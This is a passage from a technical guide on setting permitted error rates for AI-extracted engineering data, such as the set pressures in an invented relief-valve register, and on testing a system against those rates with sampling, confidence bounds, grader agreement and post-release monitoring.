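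Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they classified a sample of errors on large drawings. The model had failed to reconstruct how objects related to one another in 47 percent of the errors and had misread a local detail in only 12 percent. But when the group supplied four enlarged, overlapping sections along with the full sheet, the average score of four models rose from 36 to 49 percent. Some apparent failures of reasoning may therefore start with a line or symbol that the model couldn't read clearly.

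The type of question also explains much of the low scoring on the BIBIMBAP building-model benchmark. On the 55 tasks that require reading a building model but not editing it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.3 percent, GPT-5.4 22.4 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 20.6 percent. Of these tasks, 40 call for a calculation or an architectural judgement, such as which door people would perceive as the entrance. The category scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6 got about 14 of those 40 right and about 12 of the other 15.

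Twelve correct answers out of 15 is encouraging for simpler questions, but the sample is tiny and Kujat and colleagues built small, clean files for the test. The other two models answered only about 6 of the 15 correctly. A correct answer could also be luck, as when GPT-5.4 searched for a door labelled as the entrance, found none, and picked the first door in the file, which happened to be the right one. Models also returned quantities in the wrong units even when the task specified the unit.

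### Newer models

Some of the spread in the table is due to the age of the models. On the large drawings, GPT-5.5 scored 33 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53 percent. On the architectural sheets alone, the score rose from 18 to 49 percent. An engineer who rejected extraction from drawings because of the older model's score would have been out of date one version later. But Qwen3.8-Flash scored 25 percent, about a point less than the older Qwen3.7-Flash, so a firm that changes models has to measure accuracy again.

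The most recent large test, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), is also deliberately difficult. Its 100 artificial documents combine long tables, diagrams, charts and special definitions. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of them without error, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59. The most accurate version of LlamaIndex's own product, Agentic Plus Max Effort, extracted 56 at a lower cost per page.

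The group tested each draft document on several extraction systems and aimed for tasks that few or none of them got completely right. The 61 percent therefore doesn't indicate how systems would do on ordinary datasheets, and Zhang and colleagues note that many systems now score above 95 percent on most older benchmarks. Scoring whole documents is also much stricter than scoring individual values, since the documents average more than 1,400 values each. If errors were independent, a system that read 99.95 percent of values correctly would get a 1,000-value document entirely right only about 61 percent of the time (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

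None of these tests used nuclear or aerospace records, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published score for the newest models on either. The nearest evidence for aerospace is in the parts-diagram collection, where three of the ten manuals cover aircraft engines. Those three supplied 173 of the 2,056 diagrams, but Kumar and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

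## Setting the permitted error rate from the consequences

No single accuracy threshold suits every field, because an error rate that is tolerable for part numbers may be far too high for set pressures. If the owner of the invented valve register asked for 99 percent accuracy in every field, the register could have 10 wrong set pressures. Raising the requirement to 99.999 percent would force people to check thousands of values that a supplier or fitter will check anyway.

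A single threshold also allows errors to be concentrated in one field. A register of 10,000 values that is 99.5 percent correct has 50 errors. If all 50 are among its 1,000 set pressures, 5 percent of the set pressures are wrong. The owner therefore needs a permitted error rate for each field.

### Tracing what an error would do

The owner can work out these rates in four steps:

1. List every use of the field.
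2. For each use, work out what would happen if the value were wrong, missing or invented.
3. Ask whether a later step in the work would catch the error before it did harm.
4. Set a permitted rate for each kind of error, based on the use where it would do the most damage.

Safety engineers already do something similar for other data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, treats correctness and completeness as separate properties of data in its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026). Anyone claiming to follow the guidance has to assess the effects of missing data as well as wrong data. The 2025 edition describes two ways to trace these effects. An engineer can start from each function of a system and ask which data it needs, or start from each piece of data and trace what an error in it would affect. SCSC expects engineers to do both for medium- and high-risk systems.

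The second approach shows that the valve's tag number is important because it links the valve to its vessel. If the system misreads a tag, it may assign a correct set pressure to the wrong vessel.

Set pressure shows why each use needs its own trace. In the earlier example, a valve's set pressure of 150 psi was recorded as 150 bar, and the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure is 12 bar. When an inspector compares the register with the vessel's limit, the valve fails the check by a wide margin, and somebody opens the datasheet and finds the mistake. But if a buyer uses the same entry to order a replacement, the new valve may arrive set to 150 bar and stay shut while the vessel ruptures.

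The direction of the error also matters. If another valve on a 12-bar vessel is set to 15 bar but the system records 10, the valve passes the inspector's check and the vessel stays unprotected. That error may never be discovered, whereas an error that makes a safe valve look dangerous wastes an hour or two.

These traces are valid only for the listed uses. If an engineer later takes relieving temperatures from the register to size new valves, the owner has to repeat the steps for that field.

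### Which kind of error does most harm

A blank in a record is often the least harmful error because the user can see that something is missing and look it up, whereas a plausible wrong number gives them no reason to check. In a list, however, a missing item leaves no visible gap, so an omission can do more harm than a wrong entry.

| Task | Wrong value | Missing value | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
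| Set a valve after an overhaul | Technician sets the wrong pressure | Technician looks up the datasheet | Technician sets a pressure that nobody specified |
| List the fire doors to inspect | Inspector may notice the correct rating on the door's label | Nobody inspects the door | Inspector looks for a door that doesn't exist |
| Order a spare valve | Supplier may send the wrong part | Buyer looks up the number | Supplier probably rejects the number |
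| Record first-aid advice for a chemical | First-aider may give the wrong treatment | First-aider may think no special treatment is needed | First-aider may follow advice the manufacturer never gave |

The first-aid example shows that even a visible blank can do harm if the reader takes it to mean "none". The same error can occur in software, because many spreadsheet formulas treat an empty cell as zero. A missing back pressure could then enter a calculation as 0.

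These differences affect which system to choose. Suppose system A gets 1 percent of values wrong and misses 1 percent, while system B gets 0.1 percent wrong and misses 5 percent. System B is better for valve settings, provided that a person looks up every blank, because it makes a tenth as many wrong entries, even though its overall accuracy is lower (94.9 percent against 98 percent). System A is better for the list of fire doors because it misses fewer. A developer can often trade one kind of error for the other, for instance by telling the model to return null whenever it is unsure, but needs to know which errors the user can tolerate.

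### A wrong weight at Melbourne

Assuming that a later step will catch an error is risky. On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board struck its tail on the runway at Melbourne and ran off the end before taking off. In *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the accident to a one-digit error in the take-off weight. The first officer typed 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into a laptop that calculates take-off speeds and engine settings, so it produced settings for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter.

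A person made this error, but an extraction system could easily make the same one. The crew's procedures included five further checks:

- The captain checked the laptop's figures in a busy cockpit and didn't notice the weight.
- The crew were supposed to compare the laptop's weight aloud with the one in the aircraft's flight computer, but left this out.
- They compared the settings entered in the aircraft with a copy on the flight plan, which came from the same wrong calculation.
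- When the first officer read out the weight from the flight plan, he took the discrepancy for a copying slip and corrected the plan. The speeds and engine settings stayed as they were.
- The captain confirmed a reference speed of 265 knots, although the laptop had given 225 and the two should have agreed to within 2 knots. ATSB suggests that he may have missed the difference because both numbers end in 5.

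The flight was several minutes ahead of schedule at this point, so the crew weren't short of time. During the take-off run, the captain realised something was wrong and called for full thrust. The aircraft hit a light and several antennae beyond the runway, climbed away with serious damage to its underside, and later landed safely.

If each of the five checks independently caught 90 percent of errors, together they would miss only one error in 100,000 (0.1⁵). But the crew skipped one check, and another compared the wrong settings with a copy of the same settings. When tracing an error, an engineer should count a later check only if it compares the value with an independent source and people will reliably carry it out.

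In a study of the 20 years to 2009, the ATSB found at least one serious incident a year involving wrong take-off figures, so the accident was not isolated. Crews apparently could not recognise figures that were unreasonable for their flight, and they usually noticed the aircraft's poor acceleration late or not at all.

### A missing requirement on a Mars lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and never made contact again. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how engineers transferred the requirements for detecting touchdown from a change summary to the software specification but left out one sentence. That sentence said the software must not use the touchdown sensors' data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface.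 The project later changed this height to 40 metres.

The sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, at about 1,500 metres. The software stored this signal as a touchdown. At 40 metres, it began to act on the sensor data, and the stored signal would have made it shut down the engines immediately. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

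The software specification also guided the testing, so the omitted requirement wasn't tested at any level. In a separate test of the legs, the sensors couldn't register anything because of an error in a wiring drawing. The team corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test.

The omission probably contributed to the loss, but this is unproven. The lander sent no data during its descent, so other failures remain possible, although JPL's board had "little doubt" that the engines shut down early. A second official review, by the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, considered an early shutdown almost certain if the lander reached the final, engine-powered part of its descent. The missing sentence didn't mention false signals, so the designers might have made the same mistake even if they had read it.

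If the system leaves a valve out of the register, the omission could go unnoticed in the same way. The maintenance planner won't schedule the valve and the inspector won't compare it with its vessel, because both work from the register. Someone has to check the register against an independent source, such as the plant's piping diagrams, to find the omission.

### The cost of checking and the cost of errors

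For errors that only cost money, the owner can calculate when it is worth paying a person to check. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *e*, the error rate of the values before anyone reviews them
- *d*, the share of those errors that a reviewer catches
- *L*, the average loss from an uncaught error
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one value

Without review, the expected loss per value is *eL*. With review, the owner pays *c* for every value and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is cheaper when

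*c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L* < *eL*

which simplifies to

*edL* > *c*

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. The two are equal when the error rate is *c*/(*dL*), the break-even rate. If the system makes errors less often than this, checking its values costs more than it saves.

Suppose that a review takes two and a half minutes of a technician's time at $72 an hour, so *c* is $3, and that the reviewer catches 90 percent of errors. The section on human review gives measured catch rates.

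| Loss from an uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.3% | 1 in 30 |
| $10,000 | 0.033% | 1 in 3,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.00033% | 3 in a million |

If the system gets 2 percent of the register's 1,000 part numbers wrong and each error costs $100, reviewing every part number would cost $3,000 and save about $1,800. The owner would do better to accept the errors. If each error cost $1 million, the same review would save about $18 million, but the reviewer would still miss about two of the 20 errors, with an expected loss of $2 million. Even when the rule shows that review is worth its price, the remaining errors may be unacceptable.

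The loss *L* is usually the hardest number to estimate because most errors do no damage. A wrong set pressure causes a rupture only if the vessel also overheats or overfills and other protection fails. If one such error in a thousand led to a $50 million accident, *L* would be $50,000 and the break-even rate about 7 in 100,000. If the chance were one in a hundred, the break-even rate would be about 7 in a million. An engineer who can't tell which chance is closer to the truth should use the stricter rate.

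Factories have used a similar rule for decades to decide whether to inspect incoming parts. In 1986, the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a "tipping point" at which a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything (Baudin, 2017). He considered checking samples of each delivery a waste of money. This all-or-none rule depends on certain assumptions (SPC for Excel, *Inspecting Supplier Material*, 2005).

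If every extracted value in a group is equally likely to be wrong and every error is equally harmful, then either all the values are worth checking or none are, because checking half of them would prevent half the expected harm for half the work. The owner still needs to check a sample to estimate the error rate, *e*.

The error rate may change over time. Papadakis, who examined several manufacturing cases in 1985, called it a critical assumption that the factory monitors its process continuously and keeps out batches made while something was wrong. Datasheets from a new manufacturer, with an unfamiliar layout, could be like a bad batch. The owner should apply the rule separately to each group of similar documents, and have people check any new group until its error rate is known. Some of the factories Papadakis studied hoped to improve their processes enough to stop inspecting everything,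 but never managed it.

### Fixed targets where lives are at stake

Many safety engineers would object to using expected cost when an error could kill someone. The calculation requires putting a price on a death. It also lets the owner weigh savings on review against a danger to operators, who get none of those savings. And it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $1, even if losing $1 million would bankrupt the company.

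The usual alternative is to sort data into classes by consequence and set a requirement for each class in advance. This also involves a judgement about acceptable risk, since any permitted error rate above zero allows some chance of an accident. But the people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, can debate a published target, and a project manager can't relax it when money is short.

Aviation provides the clearest example. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets rules for the data that pilots and navigation systems use in Annex 15 to its founding convention. Annex 15 used to give each class of data a maximum probability of error:

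| Class | Chance that using corrupted data would put the flight at severe risk | Former limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 |
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million |

All three classes have the same worst outcome, a possible catastrophe, but they differ in how likely an error is to lead to it. A similar classification would work for the valve register, where many errors could at worst lead to a ruptured vessel, but some are much more likely to do so than others.

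ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 37 to Annex 15* (2013) removed the probabilities from ICAO's rules from 14 November 2013, but kept the three classes and their definitions. A 2012 ICAO proposal had listed "integrity classification and levels" among the planned changes. The amendment instead describes how organisations must handle each class. They must avoid corrupting routine data. For essential data, they must make sure that no corruption occurs at any stage, adding processes if needed. For critical data, they must also analyse the whole system for possible faults and add protection against each one.

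Later changes have also focused on process. International Airport Review reports that Amendment 40 to Annex 15 places more emphasis on quality controls along the data chain and supports digital data that software can check automatically. Annex 15 had reached Amendment 45 by May 2026, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Summary of Amendments Amendment 45 to Annex 15* (2026).

For detailed methods, ICAO's 2013 text refers to two joint standards from RTCA, an American industry body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE. DO-200A/ED-76 covers how aeronautical data is processed, and DO-201A/ED-77 covers the requirements the data must meet. Older contracts and manuals may still quote the three probabilities, so an engineer who sees those figures should check which edition of the rules applies.

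The old limits also applied only to integrity, which is narrower than the accuracy of an extraction system. ICAO defines integrity as assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origin or last authorised change. Software can provide much of this assurance for electronic files. ICAO requires a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a number that software calculates from a file's contents and recalculates later to detect changes. A random change has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the number the same. But if a language model misreads a value before the software first calculates the number, the check will not detect the error.

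SCSC has also avoided tying its classes to probabilities. Its 2025 edition assigns each data risk an assurance level from 0 to 4, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be. A minor and unlikely harm gets level 0, while a catastrophic harm gets level 4, or level 3 if it is unlikely. The level indicates how rigorous the evidence of safety must be, and SCSC says it isn't a statistical measure of error. This suits data whose failure rate is unknown, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding whether to leave out human review, who needs a number to compare with the system's measured error rate.

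A sensible compromise for an extraction system is to require review of all values before use if the error rate is above a fixed target, however expensive the review. Below the target, the cost rule determines whether review is still worth paying for. Laws, standards and contracts may set a stricter limit, as the section on standards explains.

### Permitted rates for the relief-valve register

The rates below are illustrative choices for the invented register. Each is a share of all the values in the field.

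| Field | Wrong or invented value | Visible blank |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative fields, such as part number | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Set pressure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100, if a person looks up every blank |

The part number counts as administrative because the owner uses it only to order replacements, and the supplier confirms each order against the valve's specification. Ten errors among 1,000 part numbers would be a nuisance. If the owner automated the orders and the supplier stopped confirming them, the part number would need a lower permitted error rate.

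A wrong set pressure could contribute to a rupture, but only if several other things also went wrong. This resembles ICAO's definition of essential data, for which the error limit used to be 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 set pressures in the register, that rate gives about a 1 percent chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). An owner with 100,000 valves would expect one wrong set pressure at the same rate, and might want a stricter limit.

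The higher error rate permitted for blanks depends on the software not using an incomplete record until a person has found the missing pressure. But omitting a valve from the register altogether needs the same limit as a wrong set pressure, 1 in 100,000.

The cost rule can be used to test these choices. With the same $3 review and 90 percent detection, a break-even rate of 1 in 100 corresponds to a loss of about $333 per error, which is plausible for a wrongly ordered part. A rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to about $333,000. If the owner thinks a wrong set pressure would cost $1 million on average, the break-even rate falls to about 3 in a million, and review would be worth paying for even if the system met the target.

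Either way, the set-pressure target is far stricter than the accuracy figures that vendors and researchers usually discuss. A system that read 99.9 percent of set pressures correctly would still make 100 times as many errors as the target allows.

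## Testing whether a system meets the permitted rate

About 300 error-free values are enough to show that an extraction system meets a permitted rate of 1 in 100. A rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, which is far more than most plants have. In both cases, the owner of the invented valve register would follow the same steps:

1. Fix the scoring rule and the permitted rate. The rule has to say, for example, whether 10.3 bar matches a datasheet's 150 psi.
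2. Draw a random sample from the real documents, including the poor scans and odd layouts.
3. Build the answer key from the sources, without looking at the system's output.
4. Freeze the system and run it. The model version, prompt, schema, settings and any file-conversion software must be the ones the owner will use.
5. Count the errors and compute an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible.
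6. Accept the system for that field only if the bound is no higher than the permitted rate.

The rules for scoring errors should be set before anyone sees the errors, because anyone who has already seen them will be tempted to score them leniently. The owner should pick the sample from the tags on the plant's piping diagrams, not from the register, so that the test also catches valves missing from the register.

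### How many error-free values a test needs

If the system gets a share *e* of its values wrong and errors are independent, the chance that *n* values are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A system with too many errors could pass by luck, and engineers usually want to keep the chance of that to 5 percent:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *e*)

For an error rate of 1 percent, this comes to 298.07, so the test needs 299 values with no errors. For 0.1 percent it needs 2,995, and for 1 in 100,000 it needs 299,572. The number needed is about 3 ÷ *e*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *e*) is almost exactly −*e* when *e* is small.

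A system with a true error rate of 1 percent or more would extract 299 values without an error at most 5 percent of the time. Engineers call this 95 percent confidence. To reduce the chance of passing such a system to 1 percent, the test needs 459 values.

The 5 percent chance of passing applies to a single attempt. If a developer tests ten versions, each on a fresh sample, and every version has a true error rate of 1 percent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Testing a revised version on the old sample is worse, because the developer may have changed the prompt to fix the errors that sample revealed.

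### When the test finds an error

One error doesn't rule the system out, but it raises the bound. With *k* errors in *n* values, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain *k* or fewer errors 5 percent of the time. For one error, the bound *u* solves

(1 − *u*)ⁿ + *nu*(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

In a sample of 299 values, the bound is 1.0 percent with no errors, 1.6 percent with one and 2.1 percent with two. A test that allows one or two errors therefore needs a larger sample to reach the same bound.

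| Permitted rate | Sample if no errors | Sample if one error | Sample if two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

The smallest test is often a poor choice because it fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, would pass the 299-value test only 74 percent of the time. It would pass the 628-value test, which allows two errors, 97 percent of the time.

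The engineer has to choose the sample size before starting. If the engineer plans to check 299 values but extends the sample to 473 after finding one error, a system with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5 percent.

The textbook margin of error, ±1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured error rate and *n* is the sample size, doesn't work here. If the test finds no errors, the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the system is perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that 95 percent intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

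The bounds above come from the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation. A little extra caution does no harm in a safety test, and the choice hardly matters when there are no errors, since the Bayesian calculation requires 298 values instead of 299.

Software can cause a bigger discrepancy because many programs report a two-sided interval by default. For 299 error-free values, the upper end of that interval is 1.2 percent. The one-sided bound in this test corresponds to the upper end of a two-sided 90 percent interval.

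### What testing can show about the relief valves

The part numbers in the invented register have a permitted rate of 1 in 100, so 299 error-free part numbers would be enough. But the register is a fixed set of 1,000, and each part number checked leaves one fewer that could be wrong, so the owner could stop at 238.

The permitted error rate for set pressures is 1 in 100,000. If the owner checked all 1,000 set pressures in the register and found no errors, the upper bound on the system's error rate would still be about 0.3 percent, or 300 times the permitted rate. To bring the bound down to the permitted rate, the owner would have to collect and check 299,572 set pressures without finding an error, which would cost almost $900,000 at $3 each. Checking the 1,000 in the register costs $3,000.

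The owner could instead try to show that this particular register has no wrong set pressures. Even one error in 1,000 would exceed the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000, so the test has to be able to catch a single error. To do that with 95 percent confidence, a person would have to check 950 of the 1,000 values, which leaves a 5 percent chance that a lone error is among the 50 unchecked. The test would then be a human review of nearly every value. Testing alone therefore can't justify leaving the set pressures unchecked, however well the system performs.

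### Errors that bunch within documents

The sample sizes above assume independent errors, but in a sample of whole documents the errors tend to bunch. Statisticians describe the bunching with a within-document correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors fall independently and 1 if every document is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* values from each document, a sample of *N* values carries roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

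*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Grill and colleagues used ten documents with 235 fields each in their safety data sheet study. They don't report a correlation between errors in the same document, but if it were 0.05, the divisor would be 1 + 234 × 0.05 = 12.7, and the 2,350 values would be as informative as about 185 independent ones. If a system made no errors on such a sample, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.6 percent, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 0.13 percent.

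Adding ten more documents would double the information, while extracting more fields from the same ten would barely help. At this correlation, ten documents are equivalent to at most 200 independent values (10 ÷ 0.05), no matter how many fields each one has.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of bunching on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the uncertainty in the score was three times as large once the calculation allowed for bunching, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On the other, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the uncertainty grew by 10 percent. An engineer therefore has to estimate the correlation from the test results rather than assume a value.

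That estimate is unreliable when there are few documents. In their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction also gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate.

The owner can avoid the problem more simply by taking one value from each of many documents. If the owner picks 299 datasheets at random from the register and checks one part number on each, the calculation holds for that register, even if all the errors come from one manufacturer. It does not cover datasheets from a new manufacturer that arrive next year.

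### Errors in the answer key

A test also depends on the accuracy of its answer key. Kumar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 build the key for their parts diagrams by reading the tables in the manuals. People then compared 50 of the extracted tables with the originals and found 819 of 830 items correct (98.7 percent). They checked only item numbers and descriptions, so the accuracy of the key's part numbers and quantities is unknown.

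This is good enough for comparing models that miss more than a tenth of the items. But if a key for the valve register had the same error rate, a perfect system would appear to make about four errors in 299 values and would fail the test for a 1 percent rate.

Reviewers find errors like these when they recheck every mismatch between the system and the key against the source. A mistake that the key and the system share is more dangerous, because it produces no mismatch to recheck. Shared mistakes are more likely if a similar model built the key, or if the person who built it could see the system's answers.

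Two people should therefore read each sampled value from the source independently, and a third should settle any differences. *QuArch* (2025), a set of questions on computer architecture, graded 925 model responses in a similar way, and a third expert settled 84 of them.

Double reading can still miss errors. If each reader gets 1 value in 100 wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 in 10,000. A vendor that pooled 300,000 set pressures from many customers could then have about 30 values that both readers got wrong. Where a digit is smudged, both readers and the system might read the same wrong number. One such case would hide an error that should have failed the system, so even a vendor with enough data would struggle to prove a rate of 1 in 100,000.

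### What agreement between graders shows

Software can compare a set pressure with the key. Answers in sentences need a grader, either a person or another model, and graders disagree. Researchers often measure how far they agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies the usual cut-offs: 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable.

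Alpha can be low even when graders agree on most answers. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and they disagree on 8. They agree 92 percent of the time, but together they gave 188 passes and only 12 fails. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would have disagreed on about 11.3 answers. Alpha is therefore 1 − 8/11.3, or about 0.29. It is low because the graders agree poorly about which answers are bad, and that is the agreement that matters most in a safety test.

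*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar real case. At least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92 percent of multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, yet alpha was 0.34. Agreement between two of three experts is also a lenient definition of consensus.

Hellin and colleagues tested their scoring method on 74 answers about building models. Two human experts had alphas of 0.32 to 0.57, depending on the criterion, so their grades were unreliable by the usual cut-offs. Two AI judges had alphas of 0.70 to 1.00.

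The experts disagreed mostly about how to read the scoring rules. They discussed the 20 answers they had graded differently and settled 18, which raised alpha to at least 0.88. On one of the other two, they couldn't agree whether an answer is incomplete if it leaves out a window's name. An engineer can prevent much of this disagreement by having the graders practise on a few answers and clarify the scoring rules before the test begins.

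The AI judges' high alphas show that they were consistent, but not that they were correct. Both judges passed the badly overstated wall length mentioned earlier. Their alphas fell to between 0.48 and 0.85 when their grades were compared with those the experts reached after discussion. Hellin and colleagues say that they tested whether graders agree when given the same key, not whether the judgements would be correct without one.

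An AI judge can also agree well with people and still miss errors. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) describes a system that extracts test procedures from documents about Ethernet switches. The AI judge agreed with human graders at 0.72 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. In two of the disagreements, the judge had missed that the system mistook parameter settings for steps in a procedure, though most of the disagreements had other causes. If a judge missed the only two errors in a 299-value test, the upper bound on the error rate would come out as 1.0 percent instead of 2.1 percent.

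### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system can read the same datasheet correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four close variants.

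The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right on every run of every variant in a group. With several attempts, they could solve every group at least once, so the drop came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Errors in reading images accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the models.

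These figures don't predict error rates on datasheets, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of five models had failed in trials. The exam therefore contains more pitfalls than ordinary work does. The results do show that a high score on one run is weak evidence that the next run will get the same values right.

Average scores can hide this instability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ran its tests three times, and the models' overall scores hardly changed, but only 79 percent of the individual tests had the same result every time. Similarly, two runs of the valve register could both be 99 percent accurate but get different part numbers wrong.

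For a one-off register, the owner can avoid the problem by running the system once, keeping the output, and comparing the sampled valves with that output. If someone reruns the system later, the new output needs a new test.

A system that will keep reading new documents should read the test sample several times. This makes the estimate more precise, but less so than adding documents. In an example from Miller, reading each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeats don't increase the sample size, so 100 part numbers read three times count as a sample of 100.

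Most models have a temperature setting that controls how random their output is. Miller advises against lowering it just to make test results steadier. At the lowest setting, a value that the system used to misread six times in ten may come out wrong every time. The owner should choose the temperature that suits the real work and test the system at that temperature.

### Testing after release

A pass applies to the document types and system version that the owner tested, and both will change. Suppose the owner keeps adding valves to the register and checks a random 60 of the new part numbers each month. The table shows how likely the sample is to reveal a problem.

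| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 60 | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (within the limit) | 16% | 1% |
| 2% (twice the limit) | 70% | 34% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% |

Stopping automatic acceptance after any error would halt a system well within the limit about one month in six. Waiting for two errors in the same month nearly eliminates these false alarms and still catches a sudden rise to 5 percent quickly. A rise to 2 percent would go unnoticed for about three months on average. The owner can catch slower changes by combining samples from several months. If nothing else has changed, five months of samples without an error amount to 300 values, enough to renew the original result.

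An illustrative stopping rule for the part numbers might be:

- After one error, find the cause and check another 60 values from the same month.
- After two errors in the same month, stop accepting part numbers automatically.
- While automatic acceptance is off, have people check every new part number and recheck those accepted since the last clean sample.
- Resume only when the corrected system has passed a full test on a fresh sample.

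If one wrong value in a field could injure someone, the first error should stop unreviewed extraction. The owner should write this rule down before release, because a project team that depends on the system will explain errors away.

Rechecking is only practical if the owner knows which values to recheck. The system should therefore log the source document, model version, prompt and date for each value. Grill and colleagues also recommend audit logs for safety data.

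New kinds of document need their own test, since accuracy can vary as much between kinds of document as it did between the building projects. Software can hold back any datasheet from a manufacturer that isn't on the tested list. If that manufacturer supplies only 40 valves, a separate test isn't worthwhile, and people should check all 40.

The system also needs a new test whenever the model version, prompt, schema or file-conversion software changes. Running the old and new versions on the same stored sample is a useful first comparison. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes some of the noise because both versions tend to get the same questions wrong. Small differences may still be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

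The owner can reject a new version straight away if it does worse on the stored sample, but a version that does better still has to pass on documents that nobody used to develop it. Model providers withdraw old versions, so the owner should have the next sample and answer key ready before the tested version becomes unavailable.

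## Accepting some values automatically and referring the rest

An extraction system that makes too many errors to run without review may still extract some values reliably enough that nobody needs to check them. Selective acceptance is a way to pick out those values. Software scores each value by how likely it is to be right, accepts those above a cut-off, and refers the rest to a person.

Two numbers describe the result: the coverage, and the error rate among the accepted values alone.

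Raising the cut-off normally lowers both. Suppose a system correctly extracts 950 of the 1,000 part numbers in the invented valve register, and its scores run from 0 to 1.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |

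A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99.5 percent accurate by quoting only the last row, even though people would still have to check 600 part numbers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calls accuracy among accepted values meaningless unless it is reported with coverage.

### Chow's rule

The usual rule for placing the cut-off comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern-recognition machines. The machine should give no answer when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from not answering.

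For an extraction system, declining means paying for a review. The owner should therefore refer a value when its probability of being wrong, *p*, is above the break-even rate from the section on consequences:

*p* > *c*/(*dL*)

This is the break-even rate from the section on consequences, applied to each value instead of a whole group. In that section, 20 of the 1,000 part numbers were wrong, and checking all 1,000 cost $3,000 to save $1,800. Suppose a score flags 100 part numbers as doubtful, and 15 of the 20 errors are among them. Checking only those 100 costs $300 and saves about $1,350 (15 × 0.9 × $100).

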